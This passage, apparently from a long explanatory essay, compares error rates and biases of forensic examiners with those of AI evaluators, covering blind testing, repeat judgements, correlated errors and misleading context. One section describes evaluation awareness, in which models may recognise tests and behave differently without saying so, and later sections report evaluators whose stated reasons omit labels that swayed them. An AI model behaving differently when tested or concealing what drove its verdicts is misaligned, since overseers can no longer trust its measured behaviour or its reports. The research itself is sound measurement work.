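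The absence of errors is encouraging, but the sample is small. With no false identifications in 143 nonmated comparisons, the upper bound on the false positive rate is about 2%. That bound is too low because the same bullet could appear in several comparisons. If each of the 51 cases counts as one trial, the bound is about 6%. The result also comes from a single laboratory, where two examiners had to agree on every conclusion.

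The mock cases were not a random sample of real ones either. The laboratory deliberately included difficult comparisons, and Neuman and colleagues warn that the share of inconclusive answers may not reflect casework. Some items may also have been too easy. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports that Peter Stout, who heads the laboratory, wants bullets that look as if they had passed through a person and hit a wall, instead of the "pretty bullets" that come out of a shooting tank. Blinding removes one difference between a test and casework, but the test items still have to resemble real evidence.

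### What examiners do when they recognise a test

Houston's examiners knew any case might be a test, and sometimes spotted one. According to Undark, an examiner who correctly reported a case as a test received a gift card, while one who mistook a real case for a test had to pay the laboratory's director a dollar. One examiner recognised a test because the gun smelled too old for the supposed crime.

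These failures of blinding let researchers compare examiners who knew they were being tested with examiners who didn't. *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), by the psychologist Nicholas Scurich with Stout and other colleagues, reports such a comparison. The Hawthorne effect is a change in people's behaviour when they know someone is studying them. The researchers found that examiners who had recognised a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive", an increase that would raise a rate of 40% to about 57%.

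If examiners give fewer definite answers when they know they are being tested, they will probably also make fewer errors than in casework. Earlier evidence also suggested that they are more reluctant to commit themselves in tests. Undark reports that firearms examiners in a 2022 survey by Scurich and colleagues, *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, put the share of inconclusive results in their casework at about 20%, while the share in some studies exceeds 50%. But the survey relied on volunteers and their own estimates. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the 20% refers to cases and a single case can contain many comparisons. Researchers may also have chosen harder items for the studies than examiners usually see.

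The Houston comparison avoids these problems, but it has others. Only three of the 11 examiners recognised tests, and recognition wasn't randomly assigned, so the difference could partly reflect those three examiners' habits or the particular items they recognised. Examiners' rates of inconclusive answers also varied widely, mainly because some examiners received far more bullets than others. One examiner gave inconclusive answers in 25% of 81 comparisons and another in 81% of 62. Nobody made a false identification or exclusion, whether or not they recognised the test, so the data can't show how much awareness changes the error rate.

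Experts disagree about the study. The psychologist Itiel Dror wrote that the Houston data refute the whole enterprise of black-box studies as conducted so far. Max Guyll, who led the cartridge-case study of 228 examiners, told Undark that several issues prevent firm conclusions. The forensic scientist Todd Weller thought that one laboratory's blind tests and national studies were too different to compare. The journal that published the paper has opened an investigation after people raised concerns, according to its editor. Stout himself is cautious about applying results from so few people to the roughly 900 firearms examiners he estimates work in the US.

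Dror's conclusion goes too far, because a change in how readily examiners decide would make a study's error rate a poor guide to casework, but the study could still show how well they distinguish mated from nonmated pairs. The Houston data are a good reason to run more blind tests, especially ones in which researchers randomly choose whether to tell the examiner that the case is a test.

### Tests of AI systems

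People who use an AI system in a trial are often volunteers. A laboratory that tries out a matching algorithm with its most enthusiastic examiners may learn little about how others would use it, because the enthusiasts may be more skilled than their colleagues or more inclined to trust the algorithm.

The choice of items matters just as much. Suppose that an AI evaluator misjudges 2% of short, clear answers and 20% of long, messy ones. On a benchmark where one answer in ten is messy, its error rate is 3.8%. If half of the answers in real use are messy, its error rate there is 11%. A developer who knows the real proportions can reweight the benchmark results to match them, but only for kinds of answer that the benchmark includes. The firearms researchers could not have used reweighting to estimate the error rate for corroded guns, because they had not tested any.

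Benchmarks often need many wrong answers to measure how well an evaluator catches them, so they may contain a far higher share of wrong answers than the evaluator will see in use. If an evaluator flags 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, about 95% of its flags are correct when half the answers are wrong, but only about 27% are correct when 2% are wrong. When a person checks the answers, their own error rate may also change, because people who rarely see a mismatch may become worse at noticing one. Researchers have tested this possibility with face matching.

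Developers can also easily overlook missing grades, which occur when an evaluator refuses to grade an answer, runs out of space or returns something their software can't read. If this happens more often with difficult answers, dropping the failures hides errors, just as dropping the pairs an examiner skipped does. Unlike forensic researchers, developers can run the evaluator again on every failure and see how often it is wrong. They can't do this for items that human labellers skipped when building the benchmark, because those items have no trusted answer.

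AI models can also recognise when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it suspects a test. If it doesn't, a developer still can't safely conclude that it took the test for real use, because it may have recognised the test without mentioning it.

Evaluation awareness seemed to make Houston's examiners more cautious, but it may affect a model differently. A model might follow its instructions more carefully in a test than in ordinary use, or an AI evaluator might grade more strictly when an item looks like part of a benchmark. In either case, the test would measure behaviour that differs from what users get.

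Developers can study this more rigorously than Houston could. They can give a model the same item twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once as an ordinary request, in random order and in separate sessions that share no memory. Any consistent difference would then be due to how they presented the item. If they find no difference, the model may still have recognised both versions as tests, so they also need to slip items with known answers into real work. For a human-plus-AI system, such an item has to pass as real work with both the person and the model, who may notice different things. An examiner may notice the smell of an old gun, while the model may pick up on a file name or on wording that real users never use.

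## Repeatability, reproducibility and the value of a second check

Laboratories often have a second examiner check a conclusion, and developers often run an AI evaluator several times or poll several evaluators. These checks catch fewer errors when the later judgements tend to be wrong on the same items as the first.

Judges who are always accurate also always agree with themselves (repeatability) and with each other (reproducibility), but judges who always agree may still be wrong. For example, an evaluator that always picks the first of two answers will give the same verdict each time it is shown them in the same order. If the better answer is equally likely to come first or second, the evaluator will be right half the time.

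*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes an AI evaluator that was consistent across repeated runs but affected by the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 0.992 for agreement with itself, where 1 is perfect. This was the highest score of the 16 models tested for consistency. When it judged each pair of answers in both orders, the share of wins for the answer shown first was 19 percentage points away from an even split. On a benchmark with known correct answers, it was right only 64.5% of the time.

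### The fingerprint retest

In their seven-month retest of 72 fingerprint examiners, Ulery and colleagues gave each examiner 25 pairs from the 2011 test, nine nonmated and 16 mated, without revealing that the examiner had already judged them. The researchers included any false identification the examiner had made and up to five of that examiner's wrong exclusions, and chose the other pairs at random.

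| First answer | Pairs | Same answer again | No conclusion | Opposite conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct identification | 265 | 236 (89%) | 20 | 9 |
| Correct exclusion | 470 | 426 (91%) | 44 | 0 |
| Wrong exclusion | 226 | 68 (30%) | 111 | 47 |

When examiners changed a correct answer, they usually moved to no conclusion, so they were mostly wavering about whether the prints held enough information. Examiners repeated 92% of identifications on pairs they had rated obvious, easy or medium, but 69% on harder pairs. Other examiners reproduced 85% of the identifications in the first group and 55% in the second.

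The time between the two examinations mattered much less. Some examiners had seen the same latent print twice during the original test, typically a week apart. They repeated their judgement of whether it was good enough for an identification 92% of the time, compared with 90% after seven months. On nonmated pairs, examiners disagreed with their own earlier answers about 70% as often as they disagreed with each other. Training all examiners to use the same threshold would therefore remove only part of the disagreement.

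Examiners repeated 30% of their wrong exclusions, and a different examiner would have reproduced an estimated 19% (15% in the 2025 study). A colleague is less likely to repeat an error than the original examiner because examiners with high error rates make a disproportionate share of the errors, and a randomly chosen colleague is likely to be more accurate.

The examiners who made four of the six false identifications saw those pairs again, and none repeated the error. Two changed to an exclusion and two to inconclusive. With only four trials, the upper bound on the chance of repeating such an error is 53%. Better evidence comes from the original test, where other examiners compared the six pairs 143 times without a false identification. But six pairs are too few to rule out that some pairs, like the one in the Mayfield case, would mislead a second examiner too.

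### Asking an AI evaluator again

An AI evaluator can change its verdict within seconds because language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model in principle always chooses the most probable word.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three evaluators three times each with identical instructions and settings. One task was the MT-Bench benchmark, where the evaluator compares two chatbots' conversations and picks a winner or calls a tie. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases, so two of its runs agreed, on average, at most 74% of the time. The fingerprint examiners repeated 86% of their answers on nonmated pairs and 90% on mated pairs. The comparison is loose because two conversations may be equally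 good.

As with fingerprints, the instability is concentrated in certain items. In Yagubyan (2026), *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same pair. The average was 2.9% for the 14 most stable pairs and 23.6% for the other 15.

Setting the temperature to zero cut this rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remainder to small variations in how the provider's computers process requests. But the order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, so position bias could explain some of it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that instability scores for two other evaluators, both versions of Qwen3, barely changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9.

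A lower temperature doesn't make an evaluator more accurate. When Haldar and Hockenmaier switched off random sampling on a test of whether summaries were factually consistent, Qwen 3's accuracy was 79.2%, compared with an average of 79.4% for single sampled runs. A majority vote of three sampled runs reached 80.6%. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) reports a larger gain at a temperature of 1, from 71.7% with one run to 81.5% with the average of eight. Averaging helps when an evaluator's errors vary from run to run, because they partly cancel out, but it can't remove an error that the evaluator makes every time.

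### Precise scores that are wrong

An audit of essay scoring separates these two kinds of error. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 AI models each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' averages ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 points below them. Yet for nine of the 12, a single run was enough to pass 0.80 on an index of self-consistency that runs from 0 to 1.

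If a model scores each essay k times and reports the average, its typical squared error is

mean squared error = c + s²/k

Here s² is the variance between runs and c is everything that repetition doesn't reduce, including the model's general severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harshest model, had a typical error (the square root of this quantity) of 243 points with three runs. The variance between runs averaged 1,877 across the models. If Sonnet's was about average, an unlimited number of runs would reduce its error only to about 242 points.

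The human scores came from online practice platforms and contain errors, so the exact size of these biases is uncertain. But a comparison with trained raters also points to a large bias. On four sets of English essays, every model tested gave lower scores than the humans overall, by 12% to 31% of the scale, while two trained raters differed by about 1%. Temperature explained little of the bias, since changing it from 0.7 to zero moved no model's average by more than nine points.

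### When the model changes

In the essay audit, all five changes of model version shifted the scores given to the same essays. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, and moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. A school that made the first switch between two year groups would see scores fall sharply even if the students' writing was no worse.

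Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, show that comparing average scores can miss the worst problem. They had old and new versions of several models score the same machine-learning research proposals, using downloadable models so that no provider could alter them during the test. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5, which a developer could largely correct by adjusting the scores. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it still wrote specific comments on each one, and no adjustment could recover the missing differences. Of the proposals that the previous version had ranked in the top 30%, 59% dropped out, compared with the 70% that would have dropped out if the new selection had been random.

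Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new version with about 200 calls on a fixed set of items before relying on it. This works only if the developer knows the model has changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an effect of a GPT-4o evaluator that appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 but in none of eight in June, under the same dated model name. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. That seems too confident, because a fault in the software around the model could also produce a measurement of exactly zero in every June run.

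Newer versions aren't reliably more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases of two model families. Only two showed a statistically reliable gain, both from replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the next size up.

### Reliability statistics that describe the items

Some researchers try to measure an evaluator's reliability without trusted answers by borrowing statistics from educational testing. Many of these have the form

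reliability = variance between items / (variance between items + error variance)

If an evaluator's error variance is 1, its reliability is 0.8 on answers whose quality has a variance of 4. On a more uniform set with a variance of 1, its reliability is 0.5, although the evaluator is equally precise in both cases.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrates the problem with KR-20, a statistic that measures how consistently the parts of a test rank the people who take it. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which of ten listed points each constructed science answer made. KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, so even a perfect evaluator would have seemed mediocre. In simulations with the error rate fixed at Haiku's 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed.

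Zhu also criticises Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is incapable of judging. Choi, Park and colleagues vary the wording of the instructions, which reveals something about the model itself, but their reliability figure still depends on how much the items differ. The error rates are more informative, although calculating them requires trusted answers. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present, so it was too lenient.

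Correcting for chance agreement can also cause confusion. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human graders on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, but its Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was only 0.49. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, but at the one-third chance rate they assume, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. Much of the gap probably arises because they excluded human ties from the agreement figure but apparently not from kappa.

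### How much a second check catches

Suppose two checkers look for errors in the same work and each misses a share p of them. If their misses are independent, both miss p². The correlation r between their misses measures how far the true figure departs from this:

r = (share both miss − p²) / (p × (1 − p))

Rearranging gives

share both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If each checker misses 5% and the correlation between their misses, r, is zero, both miss 0.25%. If r is 0.3, both miss 0.25% + 0.3 × 4.75%, or about 1.7%, nearly seven times as many. The second checker then catches about two-thirds of the errors that the first missed, instead of 95%, and if r is 1, it catches none of them.

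Misses can be correlated even if the checkers never communicate and were trained differently. Suppose each checker independently misses half of the hardest 10% of errors and none of the others. Each then misses 5% of all errors, and they both miss the same quarter of the hard ones, or 2.5% of all errors. The correlation between their misses is 0.47, entirely because some errors are harder to catch than others.

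The retested fingerprint examiners had wrongly excluded 8.8% of the mated pairs they compared in 2011. If a second examiner's errors were independent of the first's, both would wrongly exclude about 0.8% of mated pairs. Ulery and colleagues estimated that 1.7% would be wrongly excluded both times if a colleague did the second check without knowing the first verdict, and 2.7% if the same examiner did it months later. These figures imply correlations of about 0.11 and 0.23 between the errors in the first and second checks.

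A colleague checking blind would thus contradict about 81% of wrong exclusions, but the laboratory would still have to work out the right answer. When examiners changed their own wrong exclusions in the retest, only 47 of the 158 changes were to an identification. A second check can also cast doubt on correct work, since examiners changed 11% of their correct identifications.

The 81% doesn't apply when the verifier knows the first verdict, as was usual when the study appeared in 2012. Knowing the first verdict can sway the verifier. In the example with 5% misses and a correlation of 0.3, suppose the verifier adopts the first verdict half the time. The correlation rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.65, and the share missed by both is 3.3%. Many laboratories also verified only identifications, although wrong exclusions were far more common. Ulery and colleagues recommended extending blind verification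 to other conclusions.

**A panel of AI evaluators.** Running one model repeatedly provides a poor second opinion because the errors of repeated runs are strongly correlated, at 0.66 to 0.97 in the study by Yang and colleagues. Using different models helps, but only partly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten evaluators built from five small models with two styles of instruction. Ten such evaluators provide as much information about their average error rate as 3.5 independent ones, by the design-effect formula used earlier for examiners. Adding more evaluators with the same correlation could not raise the equivalent number above about five.

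More accurate models can have more strongly correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. They were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. Combining these models with the small ones reduced the correlation, but the small models were wrong so often that a majority vote of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

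Judges can agree unanimously and still be wrong. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. They agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. The correct answer was defined as the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the models' errors were just as correlated on a different benchmark, which had fixed answers, so ambiguity doesn't fully explain them.

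A person who checks a model's verdict may have different weaknesses from the model, which would make their misses less correlated than those of two models. Kohli leaves open whether panels of people and models do better. He estimates that human errors are less correlated than the models' errors, but he simulated the human panels by drawing answers at random from the same 100 people whose majority defined the truth. We can infer little from this about how often one person would catch a particular model's mistakes.

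Testing the person and the model separately can't show how their errors are correlated, but a study can directly measure how many of the model's errors people catch when they see its verdict. If the model misses 5% of errors and people catch half of those, 2.5% remain, however well the people perform alone. The test must mix the model's errors with its correct verdicts, because people who know that every verdict is wrong can simply reject them all.

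## How context and machine scores change verdicts

A second examiner who knows the first one's verdict may repeat a mistake instead of catching it. Other information, such as news that the suspect has confessed, can also sway an examiner. Psychologists call this contextual bias, which is a change in a verdict caused by information that has no bearing on the right answer. When the information comes from a machine, the risk is automation bias, which means giving the machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants.

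### Which information is relevant?

The definition needs care, because a confession does have some bearing on who left a fingerprint. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, uses a narrower test from the US National Commission on Forensic Science. Let E be what the examiner observes in the two prints, H the hypothesis that they share a source, and A the hypothesis that they don't. The examiner's task is to judge how probable E is under each hypothesis. Context C is relevant to that task if it changes either probability:

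p(E | H, C) ≠ p(E | H) or p(E | A, C) ≠ p(E | A)

A curved surface is relevant because it can distort a print. If police collected a suspect's shoe six months after the crime, that delay is also relevant because the extra wear would have changed the sole.

A confession should not affect how an examiner compares two fingerprints. If the suspect left the print, the two should look alike whether or not he confessed, and if he didn't, they should look different either way. The same is true of a criminal record. Both may change the odds that the suspect is the source, but a court can weigh them for itself. If a confession has also influenced the examiner's decision to identify the suspect, the court will count it twice, the second time as fingerprint evidence.

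An algorithm's similarity score is a harder case, because the algorithm calculates it from the prints themselves. The score passes the test. Strangers' prints that score highly also tend to look alike to people, so a high score makes a close resemblance less surprising if the prints come from different people, and the examiner should give that resemblance less weight. But pairs from the same finger also score higher on average, so a high score is also evidence of a common source. The two effects cancel if the examiner has already noticed everything the score reflects. If the score reflects something the examiner missed, ignoring it discards evidence.

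### Confessions, alibis and the decision threshold

In 2006, Itiel Dror and David Charlton gave fingerprint examiners prints that the examiners had already judged. This time, they led the examiners to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025).

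Only six examiners took part, so the 17% is based on a handful of answers. Examiners also change their minds without prompting; in the retest by Ulery and colleagues, they changed roughly a tenth of their definite conclusions. The 2006 experiment is weak evidence on its own, but researchers have since found similar effects in many other kinds of forensic work. In one study, DNA analysts interpreted the same mixture differently if they knew a suspect had accepted a plea bargain. The effects tend to be stronger when the evidence is difficult or ambiguous.

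Context could change verdicts by moving an examiner's decision threshold, without making the examiner less skilled. Thompson shows how with a signal detection model. He fitted it to comparisons from the 2011 fingerprint study in which the examiner had judged the latent good enough for an identification. In the model, nonmated pairs have an average similarity of 0 (standard deviation 1), and mated pairs have an average of 3.52 (standard deviation 1.54). The examiners' identification threshold was 2.97. The table shows the model's results if the threshold falls and the two distributions stay the same.

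| Identification threshold | Mated pairs identified | Nonmated pairs identified | Factor by which an identification multiplies the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 64% | 0.15% | about 430 |
| 2.75 | 69% | 0.30% | about 230 |
| 2.50 | 75% | 0.62% | about 120 |
| 2.00 | 84% | 2.3% | about 37 |

(Thompson gives the first factor as about 500, but his parameters imply 430.) Lowering the threshold from 2.97 to 2.00 increases correct identifications of mated pairs by less than a third but multiplies false identifications by 15. The examiner reports an "identification" either way, so a court has no sign that the evidence is weaker.

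The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The model assumes bell-shaped distributions, the estimate of the threshold depends on only six false identifications, and nobody has measured how far a confession moves that threshold. But participants in black-box studies usually receive no information about a suspect. If such information lowers thresholds in casework, the false positive rate will be higher there than in the studies.

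### A machine's answer as context

In a 2012 experiment, Dror and three colleagues searched a fingerprint database and shuffled the list of candidates before giving it to examiners. According to Stewart and Kukucka, the examiners spent more time on the print at the top and judged it a match more often, whether or not it was the true source. On a real list, the top position carries information, so favouring it is not always a mistake, but shuffling had removed that information.

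A ranked list can also lead examiners to miss the true source. Gibb and Riemen warn that if an accurate algorithm ranks 95% of eventual matches first, examiners may pay less attention to lower-ranked candidates or skip them.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether a machine's answer makes people worse at telling faces apart or only changes their threshold for judging two faces to be the same person. They gave 376 volunteers 12 pairs of faces on paper and analysed the answers of the 343 who passed a check with celebrity faces. One group saw only the faces. The other groups also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another person, depending on the group. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels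 contained no information.

Volunteers wrongly matched 25% of pairs from different people when the label was "same", compared with 17% when it was "different" and 19% with no label. They correctly matched 72%, 66% and 70% of pairs from the same person, respectively. A "same" label therefore increased both correct and false matches, as a lower threshold for declaring a match would.

The volunteers' ability to tell matching faces from non-matching ones hardly changed. The skill measure d′ was 1.24 with "same" labels, 1.38 with "different" labels and 1.39 without labels, and these differences were within the margin of error. The area under the ROC curve varied by less than 0.02. If labels distracted people from the faces, as earlier researchers had suggested, both measures would have fallen. More volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify someone (18%) than distrusted a computer's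 (8%), but labels from either source had almost the same effect.

The effect was modest. On the seven-point certainty scale, the average rating of a pair differed by only 0.39 of a step between the two labels. The full-step shift that Howard and colleagues describe refers to the middle of the scale. Their error rates imply that volunteers would be right about 78% of the time with correct labels and 71% with wrong ones.

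Labels have more influence when the faces are harder to compare. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) repeated the task with a digital mask over one face in each pair. In a second experiment, they also told participants that the algorithm was right 65% or 95% of the time. In reality, the labels were again random. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the result with a "different" label and then with a "same" label. The last column gives the distance between the two thresholds in standard deviations.

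| Faces and information | False positive rate | True positive rate | Threshold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, 2020 | 17%, 25% | 66%, 72% | 0.22 |
| No mask, 2022 | 16%, 21% | 75%, 82% | 0.21 |
| Mask | 13%, 33% | 52%, 59% | 0.45 |
| Mask, "65% accurate" | 24%, 29% | 59%, 66% | 0.16 |
| Mask, "95% accurate" | 21%, 32% | 61%, 67% | 0.25 |

Masks more than doubled the threshold shift, but participants who saw masked faces were just as confident in their answers as those who saw unmasked faces. They apparently didn't notice how much more they were relying on the algorithm. Stating the algorithm's accuracy seemed to reduce its influence, even when the stated figure was 95%, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the 65% figure. This comparison is between two separate experiments, and only 50 people saw masked faces without an accuracy figure.

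Barragan and colleagues treat these shifts as a bias to be reduced, but it isn't clear that participants gave the labels too much weight. If an algorithm were right 95% of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated to theirs, people with this level of skill should almost always accept its answer. In the signal detection model, their threshold should move by nearly six standard deviations between the two labels, but it moved by only 0.25. For an algorithm that is right 65% of the time, the ideal shift would be about 1.3, but the actual shift was 0.16. The labels were random and so deserved no weight, but participants gave them too little weight given what the researchers had told them. Experiments with random labels show that people use a machine's answer, but they don't show that people would rely too heavily on an accurate one.

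Stewart and Kukucka compared machine scores with biographical details in a simulated face search. They recruited US adults online and analysed data from 149, none of whom had professional training as far as the researchers knew. In each of two tasks, participants compared an image of a criminal suspect with three candidates, all presumably innocent, and could answer "none of them". In one task, the candidates had confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, the researchers randomly described one candidate as convicted of similar crimes, one as already in prison when the crime happened and one as a former member of the Coast Guard.

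| Information beside the face | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Misidentifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 38 |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 35 |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 37 |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 43 |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 22 |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 19 |

The scores clearly affected the ratings but made almost no difference to whom participants misidentified. With 110 misidentifications in that task, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The overall effect of the biographical details on ratings narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), but the candidate with a record received 51% of the 84 misidentifications, compared with the 33% expected from an even split.

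The design makes both results harder to interpret. The highest-scoring candidate always came first and the lowest-scoring always came last, so position could explain some or all of the effect on ratings. In the biographical task, the question was partly about who committed the crime, and a record of similar crimes is some evidence about that, though it is irrelevant to whether two faces match. The first task used only White faces and the second only Black faces, which could explain why scores and biographies had different effects. The true perpetrator was never among the candidates, so the study can't show whether the information changed how often people find the right person.

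Stewart and Kukucka doubt that professional examiners would resist such influences better, citing a study in which biasing information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as students. Many real users of face recognition are also untrained. A US government report found that people without training had run nearly 60,000 searches at seven agencies.

### Labels that sway AI evaluators

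Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on an AI evaluator by adding a label to the text it receives and changing nothing else. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave two models 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of short stories, and asked them to choose the better response in each pair and give a brief reason. For each pair, they labelled one response as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels.

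GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72% of the time when that explanation was labelled 2025 and 42% when it was labelled 1950. It also chose the first explanation 62% of the time when that explanation was labelled as coming from a human expert and the other as coming from an unknown source, but 44% when those labels were reversed. Neither model mentioned a label in its reasons in any condition.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with six older models. Swapping the dates on stories changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first one by 71 percentage points. When judging explanations, four of the six models never mentioned the date, while Gemma 3 mentioned it in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 in 57%. Those two models' choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points respectively, so mentioning the date did not remove its influence.

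A date may be relevant to a factual explanation, because an answer from 1950 is more likely to be out of date and an evaluator can't always tell from the text alone. A preference for recent dates is much harder to justify in short stories. In both cases, a developer who looked for the date's influence in the evaluator's stated reasons would usually miss it.

Averaging across evaluators can also hide an influence. In Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, six AI evaluators rated the same answers with and without the opinions of simulated peers. The opinions raised some evaluators' ratings and lowered others', and such shifts partly cancel out in an average. Other context is useful. Evaluators rated known-correct answers highly 73.3% of the time without seeing the benchmark's correct answer, and 97.5% of the time when they could see it.

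### A false note to an evaluator with tools

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether AI evaluators that can check the facts for themselves ignore misleading labels. The four evaluators could run code, query databases, open files or search the web, depending on the task. Each one judged whether other AI agents had completed each of about 980 tasks, such as fixing software or adding records to a database. Automatic checks provided the ground truth.

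In the control runs, each evaluator judged every item three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. Each evaluator then judged every item three more times with a note stating that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The main measure was the share of correct majority verdicts that became wrong.

Brown and colleagues report that, across all tasks, a single false note overturned 38% of Claude Opus 4.7's correct verdicts, 28% of GPT-OSS-120B's, 24% of Qwen3-235B's and 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The share ranged from 3% to 77% across combinations of evaluator and task type, though the highest figure comes from only 47 items. Opus was the most accurate evaluator without a note, at 76%. If every item it had judged correctly had carried a false note, it would have been the least accurate, at 47%.

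The control runs don't remove all random variation. Suppose an evaluator judges an item correctly in 70% of runs. The majority verdict of three runs will be correct 78% of the time, so a second set of three would be wrong 22% of the time even without a note. Brown and colleagues could have measured this variation by repeating the control runs. They did test a weak note, in which a reviewer admitted to having only skimmed the work. It overturned 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the confident note in a matched test. Random variation affects both figures, so it can't explain the difference between them.

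To find out how the evaluators went wrong, three AI models, one of them Opus 4.7 itself, compared the runs with and without the note and sorted the harmful changes into three failure modes:

- **Over-trust.** The evaluator finds the right answer and then defers to the note. In one case, it confirmed that all 200 customer records were in the database but failed the agent because the expert had.
- **Hallucination.** The evaluator invents evidence or a requirement. One failed an agent for sorting files in a backup folder, although that was the folder under evaluation.
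- **Under-investigation.** The evaluator stops checking too soon. One accepted an analysis of 12 made-up employees without opening the real table, which had about 300,000.

Over-trust accounted for 67% of harmful changes in Sonnet and 75% in Opus, while the other two evaluators' failures were more evenly spread. Three people independently classified 97 of the changes. They also found that over-trust was the most common failure, but they counted only nine hallucinations, while the AI models had counted 26.

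In a separate test on Sonnet, a note had about twice the effect when it cited a domain expert as when it cited another AI evaluator. By contrast, human and computer labels had influenced the volunteers who matched faces equally.

Brown and colleagues then tried four remedies on Sonnet. The note always contradicted the evaluator's original verdict, so it was correct whenever that verdict was wrong. A remedy could therefore also block useful corrections. The last column of the table shows how many out of 1,000 verdicts would be correct if 750 were correct without a note, which is close to Sonnet's actual rate.

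| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Correct verdicts per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 690 |
| An instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% | 743 |
| Guidance drawn from the evaluator's past runs | 8% | 13% | 723 |
| A second check of "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% | 703 |
| A requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% | 678 |

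Requiring evidence did little because the evaluator usually had the right evidence already and reinterpreted it to fit the note. The second check overturned a "fail" verdict only if the verdict cited no specific fault, and an evaluator can usually find some minor fault to cite. The two most effective remedies were instructions to ignore earlier verdicts, but they were written by people who knew what kind of note the evaluator would receive, so they might work less well against other misleading context.

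Brown and colleagues emphasise that the best remedies reduced helpful changes by even more percentage points than harmful ones. But there were three times as many correct verdicts to overturn as wrong ones to correct, so the simple instruction prevents about 98 harmful changes per 1,000 items and blocks 45 helpful ones. This balance depends on how reliable the notes are. These notes were right only a quarter of the time, and ignoring a genuine expert who is usually right would block many more helpful changes.

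### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest safeguard is to withhold irrelevant information. Gibb and Riemen describe how the Dutch national police do this for fingerprints. The person who registers a print knows about the case, but the examiners who compare it see little more than a case number and the unit that submitted the print. They don't handle cases from their own region, and the candidate list contains no names. If one examiner finds a match, two more compare the prints without knowing each other's conclusions.

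Some researchers argue that irrelevant information could make examiners more accurate, and they may be right. If most suspects who confess are guilty, leaning towards identification in those cases will often give the right answer. Thompson modelled the consequences in a simplified legal system that relies on an eyewitness and a forensic examiner. He gave correct verdicts a value of +1, false acquittals −1 and false convictions −10. The lowest thresholds gave the best total when 90% of suspects were guilty, and the highest did when 10% were guilty.

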